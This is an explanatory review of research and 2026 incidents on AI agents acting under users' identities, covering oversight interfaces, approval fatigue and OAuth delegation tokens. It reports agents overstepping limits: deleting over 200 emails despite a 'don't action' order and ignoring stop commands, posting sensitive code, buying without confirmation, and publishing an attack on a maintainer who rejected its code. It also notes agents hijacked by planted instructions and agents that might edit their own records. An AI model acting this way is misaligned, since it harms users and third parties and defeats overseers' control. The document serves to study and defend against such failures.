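When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without checking with them, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call it delegation regret when a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead.

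The task was to have the agent draft and send the email, so the agent did not overstep its instructions, although the term suggests it did. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. So the students partly regretted their own instruction and blamed the agent for not questioning it. This comes close to disowning, although that student was open about what they had asked for. None of the students had reason to doubt who had written the email.

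The study doesn't show how common or how strong such regret is, because people asked about the riskiest part of a task tend to name something. The email also received the lowest success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the distrust may have been about the result. The students all did the tasks in the same order, using a test account and a version of OpenClaw that offered no preview.

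Users reasonably want to see a message before an agent sends it. But the Claude Code figures suggest that people who get approval requests all day may approve nearly all of them, so a user can want to be asked and still not read the request.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. The agent could always complete the task without taking those actions, but nothing technical prevented it from taking them.

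In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct solution to the user. A test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would count this as a success.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one of the unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Agents overstepped about as often when they completed the task (19.1%), and more reasoning made no overall difference. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary work pressures, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions.

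The experiment can't show how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use, although the researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one of them. Every task was based on a known failure and put the agent under some pressure to repeat it, so the everyday rate could be much lower. The researchers may also have missed some overstepping, because they counted only the actions they had listed in advance. The one-in-five rate is more useful for comparing agents and situations than for predicting what will happen in a particular mailbox.

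Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consulting may have prevented some of the overstepping, or agents that tend to ask may also be more cautious in other ways. The "user" was another AI model that always answered and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas real users do so less reliably.

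No human users took part, so the experiment shows only that agents sometimes act under the user's identity without permission. In the forum example, readers would naturally assume the user wrote the reply.

### Who was confused in the reported incidents

In real incidents, three problems are easy to run together. Someone may be wrong about who acted, the agent may do something it had no permission to do, and the user may be unable to stop it. Five incidents from 2026 differ in this respect:

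| Incident | Who may have been wrong or unsure about who acted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted a researcher's emails | Nobody | It ignored a limit, and she could not stop it from her phone |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer | The programmer, who did not know whose agent it was | It tried to damage his reputation after he rejected its code |
| An agent took a shortcut to book a gym class | Possibly the gym | The user had not approved the shortcut |
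| An agent posted an executive's bank details at work | Possibly his colleagues | Private information reached the wrong people |
| An agent bought a swimsuit | Probably the shop | It skipped the usual confirmation |

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent OpenClaw in February to suggest which emails it would archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she pleads with the agent and orders it to stop. She eventually ran to the computer hosting it.

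Yue knew that the agent was deleting her emails, but that didn't help. She had already misjudged the agent. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had gained her trust on small tasks. Her real inbox was much larger. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the instruction to wait dropped out of the model's working memory when it had to fit in all that mail. If so, weeks of successful use on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem.

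The agent later wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but such a statement is poor evidence of what information it was using when it deleted the emails. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", without claiming the deletions as her own decision or blaming them entirely on the software.

The incident involving the entrepreneur Shane Mac is harder to reconstruct. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the agent exposed Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's chat system after several agents had shared one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the agent had mixed up the names of chats. Both accounts may be true. If the post carried Mac's name, his colleagues may have briefly wondered why he was sharing his finances, but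 any such confusion came after the leak and so didn't cause it.

InternetUA also describes a woman who wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. Her agent placed an order with the refund money without the usual confirmation step. The shop presumably took this for an ordinary purchase, even if the woman knew at once that the agent had made it.

*He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, August 2026) reported on a man whose AI assistant found a way to get him into a gym class, using a method he had never approved. Lawyers in several countries were arguing over who had committed a crime. Agreeing on what the man and the agent did might not settle the dispute, because it is about who was responsible.

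In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, describes rejecting a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an angry article about him. Unlike the supplier, who sees a person and doesn't know that an agent was involved, the volunteer knew he was dealing with an agent but not who was behind it, so he had nobody to hold to account until the operator came forward. He describes the agent as having acted autonomously, but without knowing its operator he could hardly check how much a person had directed it.

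### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases provides good evidence that users mistook the agent's action for their own. This is only weak evidence against such overclaiming, because it would hardly ever be reported. An owner who believes they agreed to the refund themselves may regret it, but they won't describe it as something an agent did. Incidents become public mostly when someone has recognised the agent's part in them, so the cases where authorship was most blurred are the least likely to appear.

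Disowning is also hard to judge from such reports because the users often tell the story themselves, and they may remember giving a clearer instruction than they did. Yue quoted her instruction, which makes her account better than most. Siegler was writing about his own habits and had no motive to hide how little he checked. Someone who lost money after telling an agent to "sort out" a problem would have more reason to leave out how vague the instruction was.

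News value also determines which incidents people hear about. Fortune (2026) called Yue the most talked about person at Meta for a day, and her job was surely part of the reason. An accountant who lost the same number of emails would probably have gone unnoticed. Several outlets then repeated what Yue had posted, as did OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents. These reports mostly go back to one person's account of one afternoon, so they provide little independent confirmation.

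Complaint counts are a poor guide to how many users have experienced a failure. Mittal and colleagues compared how often each kind of failure appeared on Reddit with the share of their participants who had experienced it, and found no relationship. Unprompted recall was no better a guide. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read a description of flattery by an agent had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

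Reported incidents also have no comparison group. People who don't use agents also post private information in the wrong chat and delete the wrong emails, and human assistants send messages that their employers would have stopped. To show that agents make such mistakes more likely, researchers would have to compare how often the mistakes happen among similar people doing similar work with and without an agent.

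An audit could at least find cases that nobody reports. With users' consent, researchers could randomly sample messages and purchases from accounts that users share with an agent, ask the users whether they or the agent decided on each one, and check the answers against the agent's logs.

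## Interfaces that keep the user involved and in the role of judge

An audit would find the refund email months after the supplier had read it, but with a better interface the owner might have stopped it before it was sent. Designers have tried to involve users before the agent starts, while it works and just before it acts, often assuming that people who feel in control also supervise well. Few experiments have measured both users' sense of control and how well they supervise, but the evidence so far suggests that either can improve without the other.

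### Settling the decision before the agent starts

The simplest approach is to ask the user for a more specific instruction. People in the ghost game mostly claimed the ghost's movement as their own when they had chosen its direction, so an owner who wrote "settle this, but don't agree to pay anything" would probably feel more responsible for the outcome. They could also check the email against that instruction. But an agent can ignore an instruction, as Summer Yue's did. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish this kind of guidance from configuration, which limits what the agent can access or do. Even with those limits, an agent allowed to send email could still use it to offer a concession. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked.

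Specific instructions also require users to know which decisions will come up, and the owner may not have known that the supplier wanted money back. With clarifying questions, the agent has to find the gaps. Wang and Pushkarna tested such questions in a system for making images, stories and videos (*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, 2026). The user describes a scene, such as a cat hosting a party. Before generating anything, the system asks questions with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" option. It also draws an editable diagram that separates what the user mentioned from what the system assumed, and shows a rewritten prompt for the user to review.

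Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the system for half an hour and compared it with their usual AI tools. The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight rated as giving them more agency. Six of the seven who rated the prompt review said the same about it, as did four of the six who rated the diagram. On a separate scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change in agency, the prompt review averaged 3.84, slightly higher than the questions at 3.66.

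Participants rated the system as a whole higher for agency (4.09 on average) than for ownership (3.22) or authorship (2.75), meaning willingness to claim public credit. One participant felt no ownership because, after being offered options at every step, they no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. The study had no control group and did not test whether people caught wrong assumptions, though one designer said the questions had exposed things they had not thought through.

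Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* that replying to emails by answering an AI's questions lowered users' sense of agency. Their system turns each request in an incoming email into a question, usually with a choice of answers. If a company asks an employee to join a committee, the system asks whether the employee accepts, then drafts the reply. Twelve Japanese participants answered six formal emails this way, six by writing prompts for an AI and six without AI. With the questions, they worked more efficiently and found the task less demanding. But they had a weaker sense of having written the replies, and felt less in control of the content, than with either alternative.

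Wang and Pushkarna's participants had already described what they wanted, so the system's questions gave them more to decide, whereas in the email study the questions largely replaced the user's own prompt and participants typed less. The email study measured agency by asking whether people felt they had written the replies. They mostly hadn't written them, so their lower ratings were fairly accurate. Both results are tentative because the studies had only eight and twelve participants.

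The email system may still be better for oversight. Participants found the senders' requests easier to understand with it, and an owner who has to choose "yes" or "no" under the supplier's request for money can hardly overlook it. But Miura and colleagues did not count bad decisions. Independent readers judged the replies partly on how well they addressed the other side's demands, so an email granting the refund might have scored well on that even if the refund was a bad decision.

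Letting users edit the agent's plan also involves them early. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports that users' trust, how well calibrated that trust was, and the results all depended on the quality of the plan and on the user's involvement in carrying it out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites He and colleagues for the finding that involvement in planning did not support appropriate trust.

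One likely reason is that a plan can look sensible but leave out the decision that will cause trouble. The agent in the mailbox might have proposed to read the correspondence, find out what the supplier wanted and send a reply that resolved the dispute. The owner would have approved this plan because it would not have mentioned a refund, which became an option only once the agent had read the supplier's emails.

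### Following the agent while it works

An interface can also show what the agent is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments in which people supervised automated aircraft and saw messages about the system's next action. The messages made people more accepting of the system and improved performance. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages also increased the supervisors' sense of control. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) reports that participants in an obstacle-avoidance task felt more agency and performed better when the system showed how confident it was about which direction to take.

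These are among the few results in which both performance and users' sense of control improved, but people were watching the tasks as they happened. An owner who has gone to a meeting would not see the agent's message "about to agree to the refund" until afterwards. If the agent waited for an answer before acting, the message would become a request for approval.

An interface can show even attentive users too much. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. They recommend showing the few signs of trouble that a person can recognise quickly. In a biology laboratory they studied, a researcher checks the analysis of a walking fly by plotting the movements of its left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, he knows without reading the log that something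 has gone wrong. For the mailbox, a comparable sign would be any outgoing message that promises money.

Continuous involvement goes further by having the user direct the work as it develops. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food deliveries to a refugee camp. Some worked without AI, some had a chatbot, and some also received a finished AI analysis. The rest started with an empty outline, which the AI filled in as they asked questions, and they could accept or reject later changes.

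In Ma and colleagues' study, people in all four groups felt about equally in control of the process, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7. They felt less ownership of the result when they used AI, and directing the analysis step by step did not detectably increase their sense of ownership compared with receiving a finished analysis. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites research in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted writing when they contributed more to it. The findings may differ because Ma and colleagues' participants chose the questions but the AI wrote much of the content.

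Participants who directed the analysis asked about a wider range of issues than those who received it finished, but involvement did not make them critical of it either. Across the three AI groups, only 2.4% of messages asked the AI to check, correct or defend a claim. AI helped people cover more of the relevant points, but not more of the risks in their own proposals. More than half of those who entered the study are missing from the study's results, and the drop-out rate differed between groups, so small differences are uncertain, though drop-out less easily explains why requests for checking were so rare.

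### Feeling in control without having it

As in the joystick task, people can take a good result as a sign that they are in control, even when a machine achieved it by taking control from them. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which participants moved a dot while a computer ignored their incorrect commands. When a delay made the game very difficult, participants felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command.

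People can also feel that a decision is more their own because it was easy. In the obstacle task, participants reported a stronger sense of agency when the system took away their choice of direction, and the researchers associate this with the lighter mental load.

Pagliari and colleagues call such illusions of control commonplace. They acknowledge the ethical problem but see a possible benefit, since an operator who feels in control may stay engaged. That benefit is doubtful for someone using an agent, because a user who feels in charge has less reason to look for decisions made without them. For example, an owner who spends the morning choosing the tone and length of replies might feel in charge of the correspondence even though the agent is deciding who gets paid.

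A useful test is whether a different choice would have changed the outcome the user cares about. Choosing between a "friendly" and a "formal" email fails this test because the supplier gets the refund either way. Refusing to pay passes, even if the agent then writes the whole email and the user doesn't feel like its author.

### Checking the result and the assumptions behind it

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows users its plan, screenshots and a written account of its actions. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve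 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The errors in the aquarium task mostly came from the agent's assumptions. In six cases the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. In the pizza task, one participant read in the agent's log that three items were in the order and believed it, though the cart held only two.

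The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The list also took the longest, averaging nearly nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the others. Each format was used with different tasks, so the list's advantage might be partly due to easier tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to approve of the process, but the mistake may be in how the agent carried out a single step.

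For the third study, the researchers built the list into the agent's ordinary display and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
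| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary one. They found errors faster with the new display, but were more confident about the ones they missed. The estimates for time and confidence are imprecise because so few people took part.

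Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. Participants could also search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

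The studies show only how the display affected oversight, because they did not measure the sense of agency. The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, since participants praised it and two people in the second study used it to find errors. For the refund, the agent might have written "I assumed you would rather pay than continue the dispute". The owner could reject that at once without knowing how the agent works.

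### Approving the act itself

Some people want an agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI, who were asked about hypothetical tasks in nine areas of life. Communication was among the areas they were most willing to delegate, and 25.3% of answers there handed over the entire task. Mental health and emotional support was the area where they most often wanted no AI involvement (31.8%). One respondent wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The researchers describe this preference as common, but only 8.8% of the written answers they could classify explicitly asked for review, approval or an override. The other respondents may have taken such control for granted or not thought of it.

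How well approval protects users depends on what they see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until you know what came before. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right.

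Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
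| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the small difference from the log could be due to chance. The fourth screen took twice as long as the first and was considerably more demanding, but people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

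People's confidence matched their accuracy best on the fourth screen. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, by contrast, the new display made people more confident in their mistakes. This may be because the fourth screen stated what would happen and let users judge it for themselves, whereas the new display included ticks that gave them a verdict.

Twelve decisions are too few to show how users respond when requests keep coming. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests a day would take someone 55 minutes, and nearly always nothing would be wrong. Approving requests without reading them almost always gives the same result, so users learn to do that. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them.

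Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Once people approve by habit, their approval is weak evidence of what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect fatigue or pressure to get work done. If a system learned from them to stop asking, it would treat approvals given out of fatigue as permanent permission.

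Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that asking users for approval less often is not a sufficient remedy. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, and another left these decisions to an automatic reviewer. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

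The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel protected already, but the groups' procedures differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why they blocked less. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions, but few people chose it, probably because they could imagine exceptions.

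*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone and saving the strongest warnings for actions that can't. This would at least direct attention to the few requests that need it, though the design needs testing over weeks of real use.

A confirmation screen could also make users reflect on their responsibility, for example by having them tick a box saying "I will answer for this message". Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents. The closest evidence concerns cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before accepting an AI's advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which these steps reduced overreliance but made the system less pleasant to use.

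Unlike a forcing function, which makes people think about the decision, a responsibility prompt may only make them think about blame. The commanders accepted responsibility and still ordered electric shocks. In a workplace, ticking a box to accept responsibility could also put an employee in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

### What the owner would see before the refund

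Suppose the owner again types "sort out the supplier problem". The agent can read the correspondence and write drafts without interrupting, because the owner can discard a draft. Software outside the agent holds back any message that would commit the business to paying money. The owner then has two decisions to make:

| When | What the owner sees | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent has read the correspondence | The supplier's request for the money it took off the bill, with a link to the original message | Refuse, pay, offer part of it or ask the supplier for more information |
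| Before a reply that promises money leaves | The original instruction, the reply, a sentence stating what it commits the business to, the agent's assumptions and a warning that the promise may be hard to take back | Send, change or discard the reply |

The question would probably do more than the second screen to prevent an unwanted concession, since the owner would refuse and the agent would have no reason to draft one. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither study of clarifying questions counted the mistakes that the questions prevented. The second screen is there in case the agent misunderstands the answer, and Hossain and colleagues' results support showing the instruction and the consequence together. The agent could answer routine messages, such as a change of delivery time, without asking. The owner would then rarely see the screen and would have a reason to read it when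 it appeared.

The owner may still feel, correctly, that the agent wrote the email, but they would have made the decision about the money themselves, while they could still refuse.

This arrangement fails if the software does not detect a promise. The agent might write "please add the amount to our next invoice", which commits the business to paying without using the word "refund". Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a test, but the volunteers in their experiment saw only accurate statements. If the software missed this promise, the email would be sent without a warning, and the owner would find it in the sent folder as before.

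## Giving the agent its own identity

If the software misses the promise and the refund email goes out, it will look like any other message in the owner's sent folder, because the agent logged in as the owner. Engineers can instead give the agent a separate identity through the credentials it uses, its account or email address, the record of what the user authorised, or a label that recipients see. Each works without the others, so an agent can be clearly identified in a server's log and still write to the supplier under the owner's name.

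### Impersonation and delegation

Many online services let software act for a user through OAuth, a family of standards that is nearly two decades old. For example, a user can let an application read their calendar without giving it their password (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Once the user agrees, an authorisation server issues a token, a short piece of data that the software sends with each request. The service checks the token before carrying out the request.

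In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force extended OAuth with *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the user. The agent has the user's rights, within whatever limits the token sets, and the service can't tell it from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the user and the agent.

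To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues a new token that combines them. If the software sends only the user's token, delegation is impossible. For the refund email, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "aud": "mail-service",
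  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "owner@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "mailbox-agent" }
}
```

The "aud" field (audience) names the service that should accept the token, "exp" gives its expiry time, here noon UTC on December 5, 2026, and "scope" lists what it permits. The "sub" field (subject) identifies the owner, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. Authorisation servers typically sign such tokens, so the agent can't remove the "act" line without invalidating the signature. If the server had left that line out, this would be an impersonation token, which would allow the same actions, but the mail service would treat the owner as the sender.

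For the people involved, the extra line changes surprisingly little:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service's log | The owner sent the email | The agent sent the email for the owner |
| Supplier's inbox | An email from the owner | The same email, unless the mail service adds a label or uses another address |
| Owner's sent folder | An email from the owner | The same email, unless the mail program displays the actor |

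The agent presents the token to the mail service, and the supplier never receives it. Delegation therefore helps someone who investigates the refund and can read the log. It helps little when an owner scrolls through the sent folder, unless the mail program shows who acted.

The "act" field also does not record who made the decision. The token would be identical whether the owner dictated the refund word for word or the agent came up with it alone.

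An impersonation token can still help show whether the owner or the agent acted, because tokens can carry an identifier for the software that requested them. But a mail program with a built-in agent might use the same identifier for messages the owner typed and messages the agent composed.

When an agent hands part of the job to another agent, a delegation token can record this by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the current actor in the outermost field and earlier actors in the inner ones. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. An investigator could see that the owner's assistant had passed the dispute to a specialised negotiating agent, but the mail service could not use distrust of the assistant as a reason to refuse the email.

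### Separate accounts and narrower permissions

Many organisations don't seem to separate agents from people. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 68% cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. These figures are rough, because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and it describes itself as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

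According to the same note, 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents. These accounts separate the agents' work from any one person's, but not one agent's work from another's. The note recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a named owner and a business purpose, and keeping records that show both the user and the agent. This is difficult when agents exist only briefly. Jai Dargan, who runs an identity-security company, told Stojan that an agent that exists for a minute won't show up in a quarterly review of accounts.

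A separate account can also limit what the agent can reach. If it has its own mailbox and the owner forwards the supplier's emails to it, the agent can't leak or delete the rest of the owner's correspondence. But limiting access can also make the agent less useful. It would lack any older messages the owner forgot to forward, and those messages might explain why the supplier lost the money.

Narrower permissions don't require a separate identity. Jones and colleagues point out that an impersonation token can also be restricted in scope, short-lived or single-use. An agent with its own identity may still have access to the whole mailbox.

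Newer permission formats can be quite specific. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* gives the example of an agent that may read only one quarter's purchase history for one class of customer, for one purpose and for four hours, and may not pass the permission on.

The same article points out that such a permission can't guarantee that the agent is working in the user's interests, since somebody may have hijacked it with malicious instructions.

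A permission also has to refer to something the software can check. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped a $40 one. The control could enforce the limit because a refund request has a field for the amount. The business owner's agent gave money away in the text of an email, and a permission to send email doesn't restrict what the email says.

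### Recording what the user authorised

Neither a name nor a permission shows what the user wanted, so some engineers propose keeping a signed record of the instruction. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone can use it to check that the holder of the key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

Neely argues that the first question in a contested deal is who authorised it and within what limits, and that the agent's own explanation does very little to answer it. He would require such records only when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, so the refund email would need one. For an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, he thinks a chat log is enough and anything more would be "governance theatre".

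In this case the record would contain the instruction "sort out the supplier problem" and permission to use the mailbox, but no limit on money. It would support the owner's claim that they never asked for a refund and, equally well, the supplier's claim that the owner never ruled one out. Signing a vague instruction doesn't make it clearer, though people might write more carefully if they had to sign.

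Similarly, a signature on an approval can show that someone clicked "approve" on a particular message at a particular time, but not that they read it. Late in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through about 95% of clearly dangerous commands, and a signature on each approval would have recorded those as human decisions. The signature proves even less if the agent can use the owner's key. Dargan adds that the record has to be kept where the agent can't access it, in a form that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, because an agent might otherwise edit the record of its own actions.

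### Labels on messages and code

A label such as "sent by an AI agent" is the only measure here that the supplier would notice. It could appear in the sender's name, in the signature or as a mark that the mail service adds. A label that the agent has to write is the least reliable, since the agent may leave it out. The label would probably help the supplier most, because they could ask the owner to confirm a surprising concession before relying on it.

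Some groups instead accept messages only from people. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium community group that works on digital credentials enforced a ban on all non-human agents on its mailing list after a bot posted without authorisation. The group wanted to attribute every message to an individual. It had only begun to discuss how members might use language models to write their messages. Banning agents as senders makes a person responsible for each message, but members could still post text written by a language model.

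Programmers have more ways to record these differences. Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes, stores several pieces of information with each commit:

| Field or line | What it records |
|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the change |
| Committer | Who entered it into the project's history |
| "Co-authored-by" | Who else contributed |
| "Signed-off-by" | Who vouches for the right to submit it |

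Git takes the author and committer from the computer's settings, so an agent working on a developer's machine usually commits under the developer's name, which amounts to impersonation. The two lines in quotation marks are trailers, which people or tools add at the end of a commit message. A trailer can name the agent as a co-author while the developer signs off on the result. This records authorship separately from responsibility, which an ordinary email signed with one name can't do.

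These entries are reliable only if people and tools record them accurately, since the author field and the trailers are plain text that anyone can omit or invent. A trailer also applies to a whole commit, so it can't show that the developer chose the design and the agent wrote the functions, which is how many programmers divide the credit.

### What the standards groups did in 2026

RFC 8693 already lets engineers name an agent in a token, but there is no agreed way to do this across different systems. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors in different kinds of token or to classify each actor by type. One service might therefore record the owner's assistant as an AI agent, while another records it as an ordinary program or loses track of it.

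The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on agent identity in February, which drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The IETF's OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September and planned more for October. Flanagan reports that the group was examining whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. She stresses that the group's discussion of a proposal does not make it a standard.

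*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco between the OAuth group and WIMSE, a working group on identity for software that runs across several systems. Participants discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The distinction matters for the refund because thousands of businesses may use the same agent. An investigator who knew the product would know which company to call, but would need the identity of the particular copy to find the owner's mailbox and the instruction it received.

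Another session concerned AUDIT, a proposal for records that follow an agent's work from one organisation to the next. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs capture separate parts of what happened, with no common way to connect the user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft for the same effort, aims to make it possible to reconstruct the whole chain from intent to execution. The November discussion was a step forward, since the IETF had declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July, but such sessions only explore whether to start formal work.

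Several other proposals overlap. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) distinguishes two that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group is working on a third approach, the AI Identity Management System. As of early December 2026, a company that wants to name its agents consistently still has to choose among competing drafts or devise its own format.

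### Whether a shopping agent has to identify itself

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting since 2025 over a shopping agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Amazon can see whose account it is but says it can't tell that software is doing the shopping. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

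Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California computer-crime laws. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon accused the company of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon's permission was necessary even if the customers had given theirs.

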